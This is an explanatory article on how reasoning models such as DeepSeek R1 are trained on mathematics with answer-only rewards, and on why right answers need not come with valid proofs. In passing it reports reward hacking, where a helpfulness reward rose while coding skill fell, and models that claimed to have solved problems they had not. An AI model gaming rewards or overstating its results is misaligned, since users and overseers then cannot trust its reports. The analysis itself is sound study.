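# Right Answers and Valid Proofs in Reasoning Models Trained on Mathematics

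## What separates a right answer from a proof?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Their training includes a lot of mathematics because many problems have numerical answers that a program can easily check against an answer key, though this check ignores the working. In 2025, several of these models scored near the top of contests that ask only for answers, but most of the proofs they wrote for olympiad problems failed when experts marked them. By 2026, the best models could write valid olympiad proofs, though most models would still produce a "proof" of a false statement.

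A valid proof is an argument in which every step that matters is true and justified, so that the conclusion follows. Rigour is the degree to which an argument justifies the steps it relies on. Many mathematics benchmarks report final-answer accuracy, which is the share of problems on which a model's last stated number, formula or choice matches the reference answer. A model can have high accuracy without producing valid proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that flawed reasoning can end in a correct final answer, and that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

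### How a language model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces solutions to mathematics problems in the same way as any other text. Training makes true and relevant continuations more likely, often far more likely, but no separate stage checks each step before the next is written. A solution can therefore include the words "by symmetry we may assume" where symmetry does not permit the assumption.

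A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer. It helps because each new token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it, so the model can use an intermediate result later or abandon a line of reasoning after writing down a contradiction it led to.

A general model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, is a language model tuned to follow instructions and please users. It will usually show some steps when a user asks for a solution. A reasoning model has also been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. It first writes a chain of thought, which can run to many thousands of tokens, with false starts, recalculations and changes of plan, and then writes a much shorter solution.

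Markers normally judge only the solution itself. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) removed the chains of thought before experts marked the models' proofs. A step that appears only in the chain of thought therefore earns no credit, just as a student gets none for a lemma left on scratch paper.

### Contests that mark answers and contests that mark proofs

Most of the evidence about models and mathematics comes from problems written for human contestants. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs a contest for school students that asks only for answers, followed by one that asks for proofs. The first, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), has fifteen questions and lasts three hours, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong ones (MAA, 2008).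 Setters can fit other quantities into this format by asking for an integer derived from them. For example, if the square of a minimum is 9/2, the question can ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 11.

HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, also uses short answers. Its individual tests have ten problems to solve in fifty minutes, each with a single value as the answer. HMMT's *Testing Information* also describes a February team round in which teams must write proofs. The HMMT scores that developers report for language models normally refer to the short-answer problems.

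High scorers on the AIME go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they must write proofs for six problems in nine hours over two days. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), for national teams of up to six school students, has almost the same format, with two four-and-a-half-hour papers of three problems each. The Putnam competition is the equivalent for undergraduates in North America. Its twelve problems, numbered A1 to A6 and B1 to B6, are split between two three-hour sessions. MAA's *2025 Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025) include an announcement telling contestants to show all the work that justifies a solution and all necessary steps of a proof.

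Some problems in these contests ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to check against a key. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n exceed d once the odd number n is large enough. Other problems require both an answer and a proof. The fifth problem of the same contest asks contestants to determine, with proof, all positive integers k for which the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients of n, divided by n+1, is an integer for every positive integer n. The answer is every even k. Odd k are easy to rule out, because for n=2 the expression is (2+2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only when k is even. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. A contestant could test k=2 and k=4 for n=3, get 5 and 41, and give the right answer with most of the proof missing.

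Proof contests need a scale for incomplete work. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) prescribe an integer score out of seven for each problem. Team leaders and the host's coordinators assess each script independently, using a marking scheme that the jury of leaders has approved, and then meet to agree on the mark. The USAMO also marks out of seven, while the Putnam uses a scale from 0 to 10, according to AoPS Wiki's *William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*.

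In *Contest Rules FAQs*, Evan Chen gives an unofficial account of how IMO solutions are marked, based partly on his work as an IMO coordinator. A solved problem earns 7. A solution earns 6 if it has a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired, and 5 if it has a small gap that isn't central to the argument. A lot of genuine progress earns 2, significant progress earns 1, and special cases, busy work and sheer length earn 0. Markers seldom give 3 or 4, because they first decide whether a solution has all the main ideas, then count down from 7 if it does or up from 0 if it doesn't. A contestant's total is therefore close to seven times the number of problems solved.

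Not all marking is this severe. In *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen, blogging as vEnhance (2024), complained that newer IMO marking schemes increasingly divide the seven points into chunks and add them up, which rewards contestants for collecting easy observations. By contrast, Luong and colleagues' basic guideline for the proof part of IMO-Bench, their set of tests for language models, has only four grades, worth 7, 6, 1 and 0, although their human markers could award any whole number in between. A correct short answer earns nothing without correct and relevant reasoning.

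### One habit, two inequalities

The difference between an answer and a proof is easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve completely. The following one comes from the training examples of IneqMath, a collection of inequality problems that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, compiled. Over all real numbers a, b and c, find the least value of

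√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²).

The expression stays the same when a, b and c change places in a cycle, so a solver might try a=b=c. If t is the common value, the sum becomes 3√(t² + (1−t)²). This is smallest at t=1/2, where it equals the correct answer, 3√2/2, or about 2.12.

The trial also shows that the sum can be as small as 3√2/2. This does not fully solve the problem, because the trial leaves out every case in which a, b and c are not all equal, and so does not rule out a smaller sum.

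Minkowski's inequality covers those cases. In the form needed here, it is the familiar fact that a path made of several straight pieces is at least as long as the straight line between its ends. Each square root is the length of an arrow in the plane, and the three arrows are (a, 1−b), (b, 1−c) and (c, 1−a). Laid end to end, they lead from the origin to the point (a+b+c, 3−a−b−c). With x = a+b+c, the proof takes two steps:

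√(a² + (1−b)²) + √(b² + (1−c)²) + √(c² + (1−a)²) ≥ √(x² + (3−x)²)

√(x² + (3−x)²) = √(2(x−3/2)² + 9/2) ≥ √(9/2) = 3√2/2.

The last step holds because a square is never negative. At a=b=c=1/2 both inequalities become equalities, so the sum reaches the bound and 3√2/2 is the minimum. The proof never assumes that the three numbers are equal.

Now take the same shortcut to a second problem. For nonnegative a, b and c with a+b+c=3, find the greatest value of

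a²b + b²c + c²a.

This expression also stays the same when a, b and c are cycled. Setting a=b=c makes each variable 1 and gives a value of 3. But a=2, b=1, c=0 gives 4, so 3 is wrong.

Checking a few values near the first guess might not expose the mistake. At (1.1, 1, 0.9) the expression equals 3.001, which is 3.00 to two decimal places. The function is very flat around the point where all three numbers are equal, and the larger values are some distance away.

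The true maximum is 4, and the proof is short. Rotate the letters so that b is the middle value, which leaves the expression unchanged. Then (b−a)(b−c) ≤ 0, or b² + ac ≤ ab + bc. Multiplying by c gives b²c + c²a ≤ abc + bc², and therefore

a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ b(a² + ac + c²) ≤ b(a+c)² = b(3−b)².

Finally, 4 − b(3−b)² = (1−b)²(4−b), which cannot be negative because b is at most 3. So the expression never exceeds 4, and it equals 4 at (2, 1, 0).

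In both problems, the shortcut is to evaluate the expression where the letters are equal and announce the result as the extreme value. Sheng and colleagues call the general fault reliance on a toy case, which means drawing a conclusion about all values from a few particular ones. The argument is equally defective in both problems, but an answer key exposes the defect only in the second, because the shortcut gives the correct answer to the first (3√2/2) and misses the correct answer to the second (4). Someone who always takes the shortcut will therefore score well on a set with many problems like the first and few like the second.

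Petrov and colleagues found a similar habit in the proofs they collected. Models often noticed a pattern in small numerical cases and asserted without proof that it continued. They grant that this heuristic may be effective when a problem only requires a number, and mathematicians use it to decide what to try to prove. In a proof, however, it omits the justification that the problem asked for.

Setters can make shortcuts less likely to work. According to AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, the range of AIME answers makes guessing almost futile. That is true of a blind guess, which has a one in a thousand chance of being right, but trying a=b=c is much more likely to succeed. Luong and colleagues had this sort of guess in mind when they prepared the short-answer part of IMO-Bench. In one problem, they replaced the general n with a specific value to make the pattern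 harder to spot. Changes like this reduce the number of right answers that come from bad arguments, but the marking still doesn't show which of the remaining right answers come from good ones.

### The four combinations of answer and argument

An answer can be right or wrong and an argument valid or invalid, which gives four combinations. The two inequalities give an example of each combination. The last column gives marks on the strict scale that Chen describes.

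| Answer | Argument | Example | Answer key | Proof marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | 3√2/2, by Minkowski's inequality | Correct | 7 |
| Right | Invalid | 3√2/2, from trying only a=b=c | Correct | 0 |
| Wrong | Invalid | 3, from trying only a=b=c | Incorrect | 0 |
| Wrong | Valid | A proof that the maximum is 4, with "3" copied onto the answer line | Incorrect | Probably 6 |

The last row is odd because a valid argument cannot lead to a false conclusion. The combination arises only when something goes wrong outside the argument, such as a copying slip, a misread question or an error in the answer key. HMMT lets contestants appeal in writing against its answer key because the key may be wrong. Matching answers by computer adds another source of error, because a program has to recognise that "all real numbers except −4" and (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞) are the same answer.

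The second row contains unsupported right answers, which are correct final answers whose arguments do not establish them. Marking only the final answer cannot distinguish these from the first row. In a contest the harm is small, since the organisers already know the answer and a lucky contestant gains a point. Outside contests, people mostly ask mathematical questions because they do not know the answer, so they have no answer key to check against.

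Suppose an engineer needs the greatest value of an expression in a, b and c, and receives a solution that consists of trying a=b=c and reporting a number. Nothing in the solution shows whether the number is right. The engineer can judge the answer only by how often the method has worked before, and that record comes from problems with known answers, which may not resemble the new one. With a valid proof, the engineer or a colleague who knows more mathematics can check the steps instead of relying on the record.

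The risk also grows when one result depends on others. If a method is right nine times in ten, and a calculation uses ten of its answers whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 percent.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always claimed to have solved it. The researchers concluded that nobody should trust mathematical results from such models without rigorous human checking.

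## How is a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 trained on mathematics?

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025 together with R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with the simplest form of the method. A preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and a later journal article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describe the training. Both models learned mathematics mostly from an answer-only reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the extracted final answer is correct. The Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm, which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses this reward to update the model.

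### The base model and the questions

R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that can continue a text but hasn't been tuned to follow instructions. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. The text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

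The base model matters because reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that the model already sometimes produces. If the model solves a problem once in twenty attempts on average, sixteen attempts have a 56 percent chance of including at least one success, but more attempts don't help with a problem it never solves.

The mathematics part of the training set has 26,000 questions from exams and competitions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads. Each answer is a number, an expression or an equation. The researchers left out proofs because it is difficult to tell whether a proof is correct. A question like the first inequality in the previous section would qualify because its answer is 3√2/2, but one like the first problem of the 2025 USAMO would not, because it asks only for a proof. The rest of the reasoning questions cover programming, science and logic puzzles,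 and a program can check those results too.

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage for R1-Zero. The researchers suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because these solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that went into them.

### From a question to a reward

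Each training step uses 32 questions. A program inserts each question into a short template describing an assistant that thinks through a problem and then answers it. The template specifies one pair of markers for the reasoning and another for the answer, and it gives no advice on how to reason. For a problem with a definite result, the model must also write its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program can find it.

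The model then writes 16 responses to the same question. The responses differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. One response may use algebra, another geometry, and a third may start like the first but then make an arithmetic error.

Another program scores the responses by two fixed rules. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The format reward depends on whether the response puts its reasoning between the required markers. The total reward is the equally weighted sum of the two. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

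### The GRPO objective

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group to determine which responses should become more likely. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each reward with a prediction from a second model, the value model, which GRPO does not use. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and predicting the final reward partway through a long chain of thought is difficult because the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it has written.

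Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

(1/G) Σᵢ [ min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − βDᵢ ]

Three of its terms have formulas of their own:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

ρᵢ = π(oᵢ) / π_old(oᵢ)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ)/π(oᵢ) − log( π_ref(oᵢ)/π(oᵢ) ) − 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
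| G | The number of responses in the group, 16 for R1-Zero |
| oᵢ | Response number i |
| rᵢ | The reward for response i |
| π(oᵢ) | The probability that the model, as it now stands, writes response i to the question |
| π_old(oᵢ) | The same probability for the version of the model that wrote the responses |
| π_ref(oᵢ) | The same probability for a reference model, an earlier version kept for comparison |
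| ε | How far the ratio ρᵢ can move before the clip takes effect |
| β | The weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model |

The advantage, Aᵢ, measures how much better or worse a response scored than the rest of its group. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale.

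The ratio ρᵢ is needed because the model changes while it is learning from one set of responses. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch. From the second batch on, the model differed slightly from the version that had generated the responses. A ratio of 1.1 means that the current model is 10 percent more likely to generate the response than that version was.

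The clip limits how much the model can gain from one set of responses. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a response with a positive advantage by more than 20 percent adds nothing further to this part of the objective, and neither does lowering the probability of a response with a negative advantage by more than 20 percent. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers set ε to 10, so a response could become 11 times as likely before the clip took effect. The lower limit of −9 had no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. Guo and colleagues explain that a low ε can stop the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one may make training unstable.

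Finally, Dᵢ estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is zero when both models give a response the same probability, and about 0.19 when the current model is twice as likely to write the response. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, but for R1-Zero the researchers reduced it to 0.001, so doubling a response's probability adds a penalty of only about 0.0002. They also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps. R1-Zero could therefore move far from the base model during training.

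### A group of eight

To simplify the calculation, suppose the model writes a smaller group of eight responses to the first inequality in the previous section, and two give the right answer, 3√2/2. Suppose also that all eight follow the required format. The format reward then adds the same amount to each and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. This leaves the accuracy rewards, which are 1 for the two responses with the right answer and 0 for the other six.

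Mean = 2/8 = 0.25

Standard deviation = √( (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 ) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

Advantage of a right response = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Advantage of a wrong response = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

One right response might prove the result with Minkowski's inequality, while the other might only check the case a=b=c. Both receive +1.73. One wrong response might contain the whole proof and then a copying error on the last line, and another might be nonsense. Both receive −0.58.

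*DeepSeekMath* writes the objective token by token and, when the reward depends only on the outcome, gives every token in a response the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces an unjustified step in a right response as much as the sound steps around it, and penalizes a sound step in a wrong response. Over many groups, a step tends to become more likely if it appears in right responses more often than in wrong ones, whether or not it is justified.

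The size of a response's advantage depends on how hard the question is for the model. If a fraction p of the responses is right, each right response has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). A single right response in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87, but when fifteen are right, each of them has only +0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the accuracy rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, so training depends on questions that the model can solve some of the time.

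### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero's training lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million responses across all subjects. It took roughly 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour and not counting the base model.

During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or from about two right answers to nearly twelve on the fifteen-question exam. Taking the most common final answer from several responses raised accuracy to 86.7 percent. The 77.9 percent figure for the finished model appears in both the journal article and the revised preprint.

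The model had probably not simply memorised the answers. All the competition questions in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning dated from before 2023, and the researchers removed any text from the base model's training data that shared ten consecutive words with a test question. But this filter cannot catch paraphrases, and the base model's data runs to July 2024, after the AIME questions had appeared.

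The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after training step 8,000. While solving √(a − √(a+x)) = x, an intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back to the beginning to check each step.

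DeepSeek's researchers treat such passages as evidence that the model had developed reflection on its own. The word counts are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because the same words can appear in a check that finds an error and in one that only sounds careful. The list also includes "but" and "however", which will appear more often in any longer piece of reasoning. Part of the growth in length came from a change at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy then jumped.

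### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was difficult to use. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and general questions. When it finished reasoning, it gave only the final answer, with no solution for the user to read.

To make R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. There were four stages:

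1. The researchers collected several responses from R1-Zero to each of thousands of questions and kept those that were readable and had correct final answers. People and language models rewrote the reasoning in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 turned each chain of thought into a short solution. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on the results, which it calls cold-start data.
2. The model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, much as R1-Zero had. An extra reward for the proportion of words in the right language discouraged the mixing of English and Chinese.
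3. DeepSeek used the model from stage 2 to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, again keeping only correct responses, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. It fine-tuned the base model afresh on the combined set. Nearly half of the examples were mathematical.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The learned rewards applied only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps.

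DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. The table shows its accuracy in percent on the AIME and the Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO). It also shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's response to another model's.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 24.7 |
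| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on cold-start data | 59.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 78.8 | 87.6 |

R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and nine points lower on the CNMO. The extra training stages did far more to produce responses people might like than to improve contest accuracy, which R1-Zero had already achieved with only reinforcement learning on the base model.

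The extra stages did change what a proof marker would see, because their fine-tuning examples taught R1 to follow its chain of thought with a written solution. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first solutions for these examples, and was told to show the key steps without adding any reasoning that wasn't in the chain of thought. The researchers had selected the chains of thought by their final answers, so the reasoning could still have gaps, and a faithful solution would have the same gaps.

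Stage 3 included a partial exception. For some questions that a fixed rule could not score, DeepSeek-V3 judged each response by comparing it with a reference answer. Its prompt mentioned the reasoning process as well as the conclusion. This judging was used to select examples for fine-tuning, but it did not supply the reward in R1's reinforcement learning on mathematics.

R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I" because DeepSeek's examples did. The researchers warn that this conversational style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They add that the vivid style mainly reflects their design choices and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

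### Why DeepSeek did not score the reasoning

A developer could instead train a second model to score responses, either as a whole or one step at a time. DeepSeek had earlier tried both in *DeepSeekMath*, using learned reward models with GRPO. In the whole-response version, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each question and scored them with the reward model. R1-Zero's training would later use a match with the answer key in place of those scores.

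Guo and colleagues decided against both kinds of learned reward for reasoning in R1, for two reasons. The first is reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. A learned scorer makes errors, and a model that samples millions of responses during training has many chances to find and exploit them. The second is that the scorer would need retraining as the model changed, which takes computing power and complicates the whole process.

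In the case of reward hacking that they document, the model's helpfulness reward rose as training continued, while its performance on competitive programming problems fell. This supports their general worry, but the experiment did not involve a model that scored mathematical arguments, so it leaves open how well a carefully trained proof scorer would work.

The answer key is much harder to exploit, because a response must contain the right answer to earn the accuracy reward. But using it leaves the arguments unjudged and limits training to questions that have an answer to match.

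### How DeepSeek tuned V3 as a general model

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, started from the same base model as R1. Its tuning was more usual, with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to improve its abilities in many areas. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (the US medical licensing examination) reports that the fine-tuning used about 1.5 million examples of reasoning and conversation.

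General models usually learn to please users through rewards based on preferences. People or models compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek's researchers based R1's rewards for general questions on the process they had developed for V3. Unlike an answer key, which checks only the final answer, a preference reward depends on the text of the response. However, a reader may prefer a clear and confident solution that contains an error, so a high score does not show that the solution is rigorous.

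The training of V3 and R1 therefore overlapped, since V3 also saw many examples of reasoning and R1 also had some training on preferences. The main difference is R1's large-scale reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 scored 39.2 percent on the 2024 AIME and R1 scored 79.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where V3 scored 90.2 percent and R1 scored 97.3 percent. GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent on the AIME and 74.6 percent on MATH-500.

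### DeepSeek's models since R1

Since R1, DeepSeek has released an update called R1-0528 and the newer V3.2 and V4 models. Their training may differ from what is described above.

By November 2025, DeepSeek's mathematical research had moved beyond the answer-only reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for writing proofs, built on an experimental version of V3.2. Shao and colleagues used a related V3.2 reasoning model to produce sample proofs, but these tended to be short and prone to error, and they had to prompt the model to revise them several times. For the new model, they kept GRPO but replaced the answer key with a trained verifier, a model that reads each proof and scores it.

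## Does a reward for right answers also reward right reasoning?

An answer-only reward gives the same credit to a valid solution and an unsupported right answer. But valid arguments reach right answers more often than invalid ones, so a model that learns to get more answers right may also learn to reason better. Researchers have debated whether this happens since early 2025. They mostly call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that covers any training in which a program checks the result, as in R1's.

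### The optimum for a single question

The case against the reward is clearest in a simplified version of R1's training objective. Suppose that the model faces one question and can assign any probabilities it likes to the possible responses. It has to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The symbols mean the same as in the GRPO objective, with y standing for a response and r(y) for its reward. The best possible probabilities are

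π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes the terms in π_ref cancel:

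J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The model cannot change β log Z. The sum that remains is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so J is largest when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula for π* to control theory in the 2000s and notes that it has the form of the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

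Now take two responses with the same right answer, v with a valid argument and u with an invalid one. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(v) / π*(u) = [ π_ref(v) / π_ref(u) ] · exp( (r(v) − r(u))/β )

The rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model generates u three times as often as v, the optimal model does too, however strong the reward is.

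### From 25 percent accuracy to 100

Suppose the starting model solves a problem validly 10 percent of the time, reaches the right answer by an invalid argument 15 percent of the time, and is wrong the other 75 percent. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the probability of every response with a right answer by exp(1/β), which is larger when β is smaller, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 100 percent.

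| exp(1/β) | Right and valid | Right but invalid | Wrong | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 10% | 15% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 27 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 90% |
| 297 | 39.6% | 59.4% | 1% | 99% |
| Limit | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Valid solutions and unsupported right answers both become four times as common. The reward therefore improves the model's reasoning, but unsupported right answers make up most of the output in the end. Someone who sees only the accuracy column would think the model had mastered the problem.

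The starting split is invented but plausible for hard problems. According to the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the ProcessBench study found that as many as 51.8 percent of right answers on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, were reached through invalid reasoning.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier would be about 72 billion, and the model would practically never be wrong. Trained models are still often wrong, so the formula shows only the direction in which the reward pushes them.

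### One set of parameters for every problem

The derivation also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes the model more likely to try a=b=c on one inequality will probably do the same on others, including those where the shortcut gives a wrong answer. Training may then reinforce sound methods more than the shortcut, because they work on more problems.

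A small change to the calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the odds that the model chooses a sound method over a shortcut are the same on every problem and start at 40 to 60. The sound method gets 90 percent of the problems right and the shortcut 40 percent. The optimal odds are now the starting odds multiplied by exp((0.9−0.4)/β). If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 148 and the model uses the sound method 99 percent of the time.

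The result depends on the success rates. If the sound method takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets all twenty right only 36 percent of the time. The shortcut, which succeeds 40 percent of the time, then earns more reward on average, and with the same β the sound method's share of attempts falls from 40 percent to 31 percent. A model may also learn to recognize the problems on which the shortcut works and keep using it there, in which case the first calculation applies again.

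Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that a reward based only on the final answer can lead a very small, single-layer transformer to learn a sound method for following paths through a graph, one vertex at a time. The proof requires the training data to include enough examples that need few steps. It also concerns a task that no model of this kind can solve without intermediate steps, so there was no successful shortcut for the reward to reinforce.

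If a model can get the answer without using its written reasoning, a reward for right answers doesn't constrain that reasoning. *BOW* (2025), a paper on next-word prediction, proves that a model can earn the highest possible answer-only reward with arbitrary reasoning. Neither theorem settles what happens in mathematics, where only some problems have shortcuts.

### Does training add solutions or only select them?

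Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. They measured pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts gives the right answer. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, from school word problems to the AIME.

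The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but that the model loses some of those solutions during training.

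Some of the base model's successes might be lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that with enough attempts, even a poor method will reach the right numerical answer by chance. Someone who picked integers from 0 to 999 at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting an AIME answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. The paper proposes a measure called Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a proportion τ of the responses are right. Using this measure changes the rankings of popular training algorithms.

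Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind right answers on the hardest problems, those with accuracy above zero but below 5 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, after one ambiguous case was excluded, and the trained model for four of six. This is good evidence that the base model wasn't only guessing, though the AIME sample is tiny. It doesn't show what share of the right answers had valid reasoning, because a problem counted even if it had only one valid chain of thought among hundreds of bad ones.

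The formula for π* never lowers the probability of a right answer on any problem, so the loss of solvable problems is surprising. One likely cause is that training samples only a few responses at a time. If 1 percent of responses are right, 85 percent of groups of 16 contain no right response, and updates from other problems may push the model away from right responses before any of them earns a reward. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) develops this explanation in a simple model with two kinds of response. It predicts that the losses will occur mostly on problems where right responses exist but are not the most common kind.

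*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new. The study tracked individual problems during training, not just the overall score. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both in a validation set and in a separate benchmark. Other problems became unsolvable and increasingly offset this gain, so a fall in pass@256 can hide real learning. The result weakens Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model sets an upper limit, although the base model may still have had a very small chance of solving the problems it failed 256 times.

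### Counting only answers with valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability. Its alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one of K attempts to have both a right answer and a correct chain of thought.

They support their view with a theorem. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, then in large groups the average advantage is positive for responses with correct reasoning and negative for those with incorrect reasoning. Training should therefore make correct reasoning more common.

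This is compatible with the fixed ratio, as the earlier example shows. All the valid solutions there have right answers, as do 15 of the 90 invalid ones, or 17 percent. With accuracy at 25 percent, right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58, as in the earlier group of eight. Invalid solutions average −0.19 because most of them have wrong answers, but the 15 with right answers still get +1.73, the same as the valid solutions.

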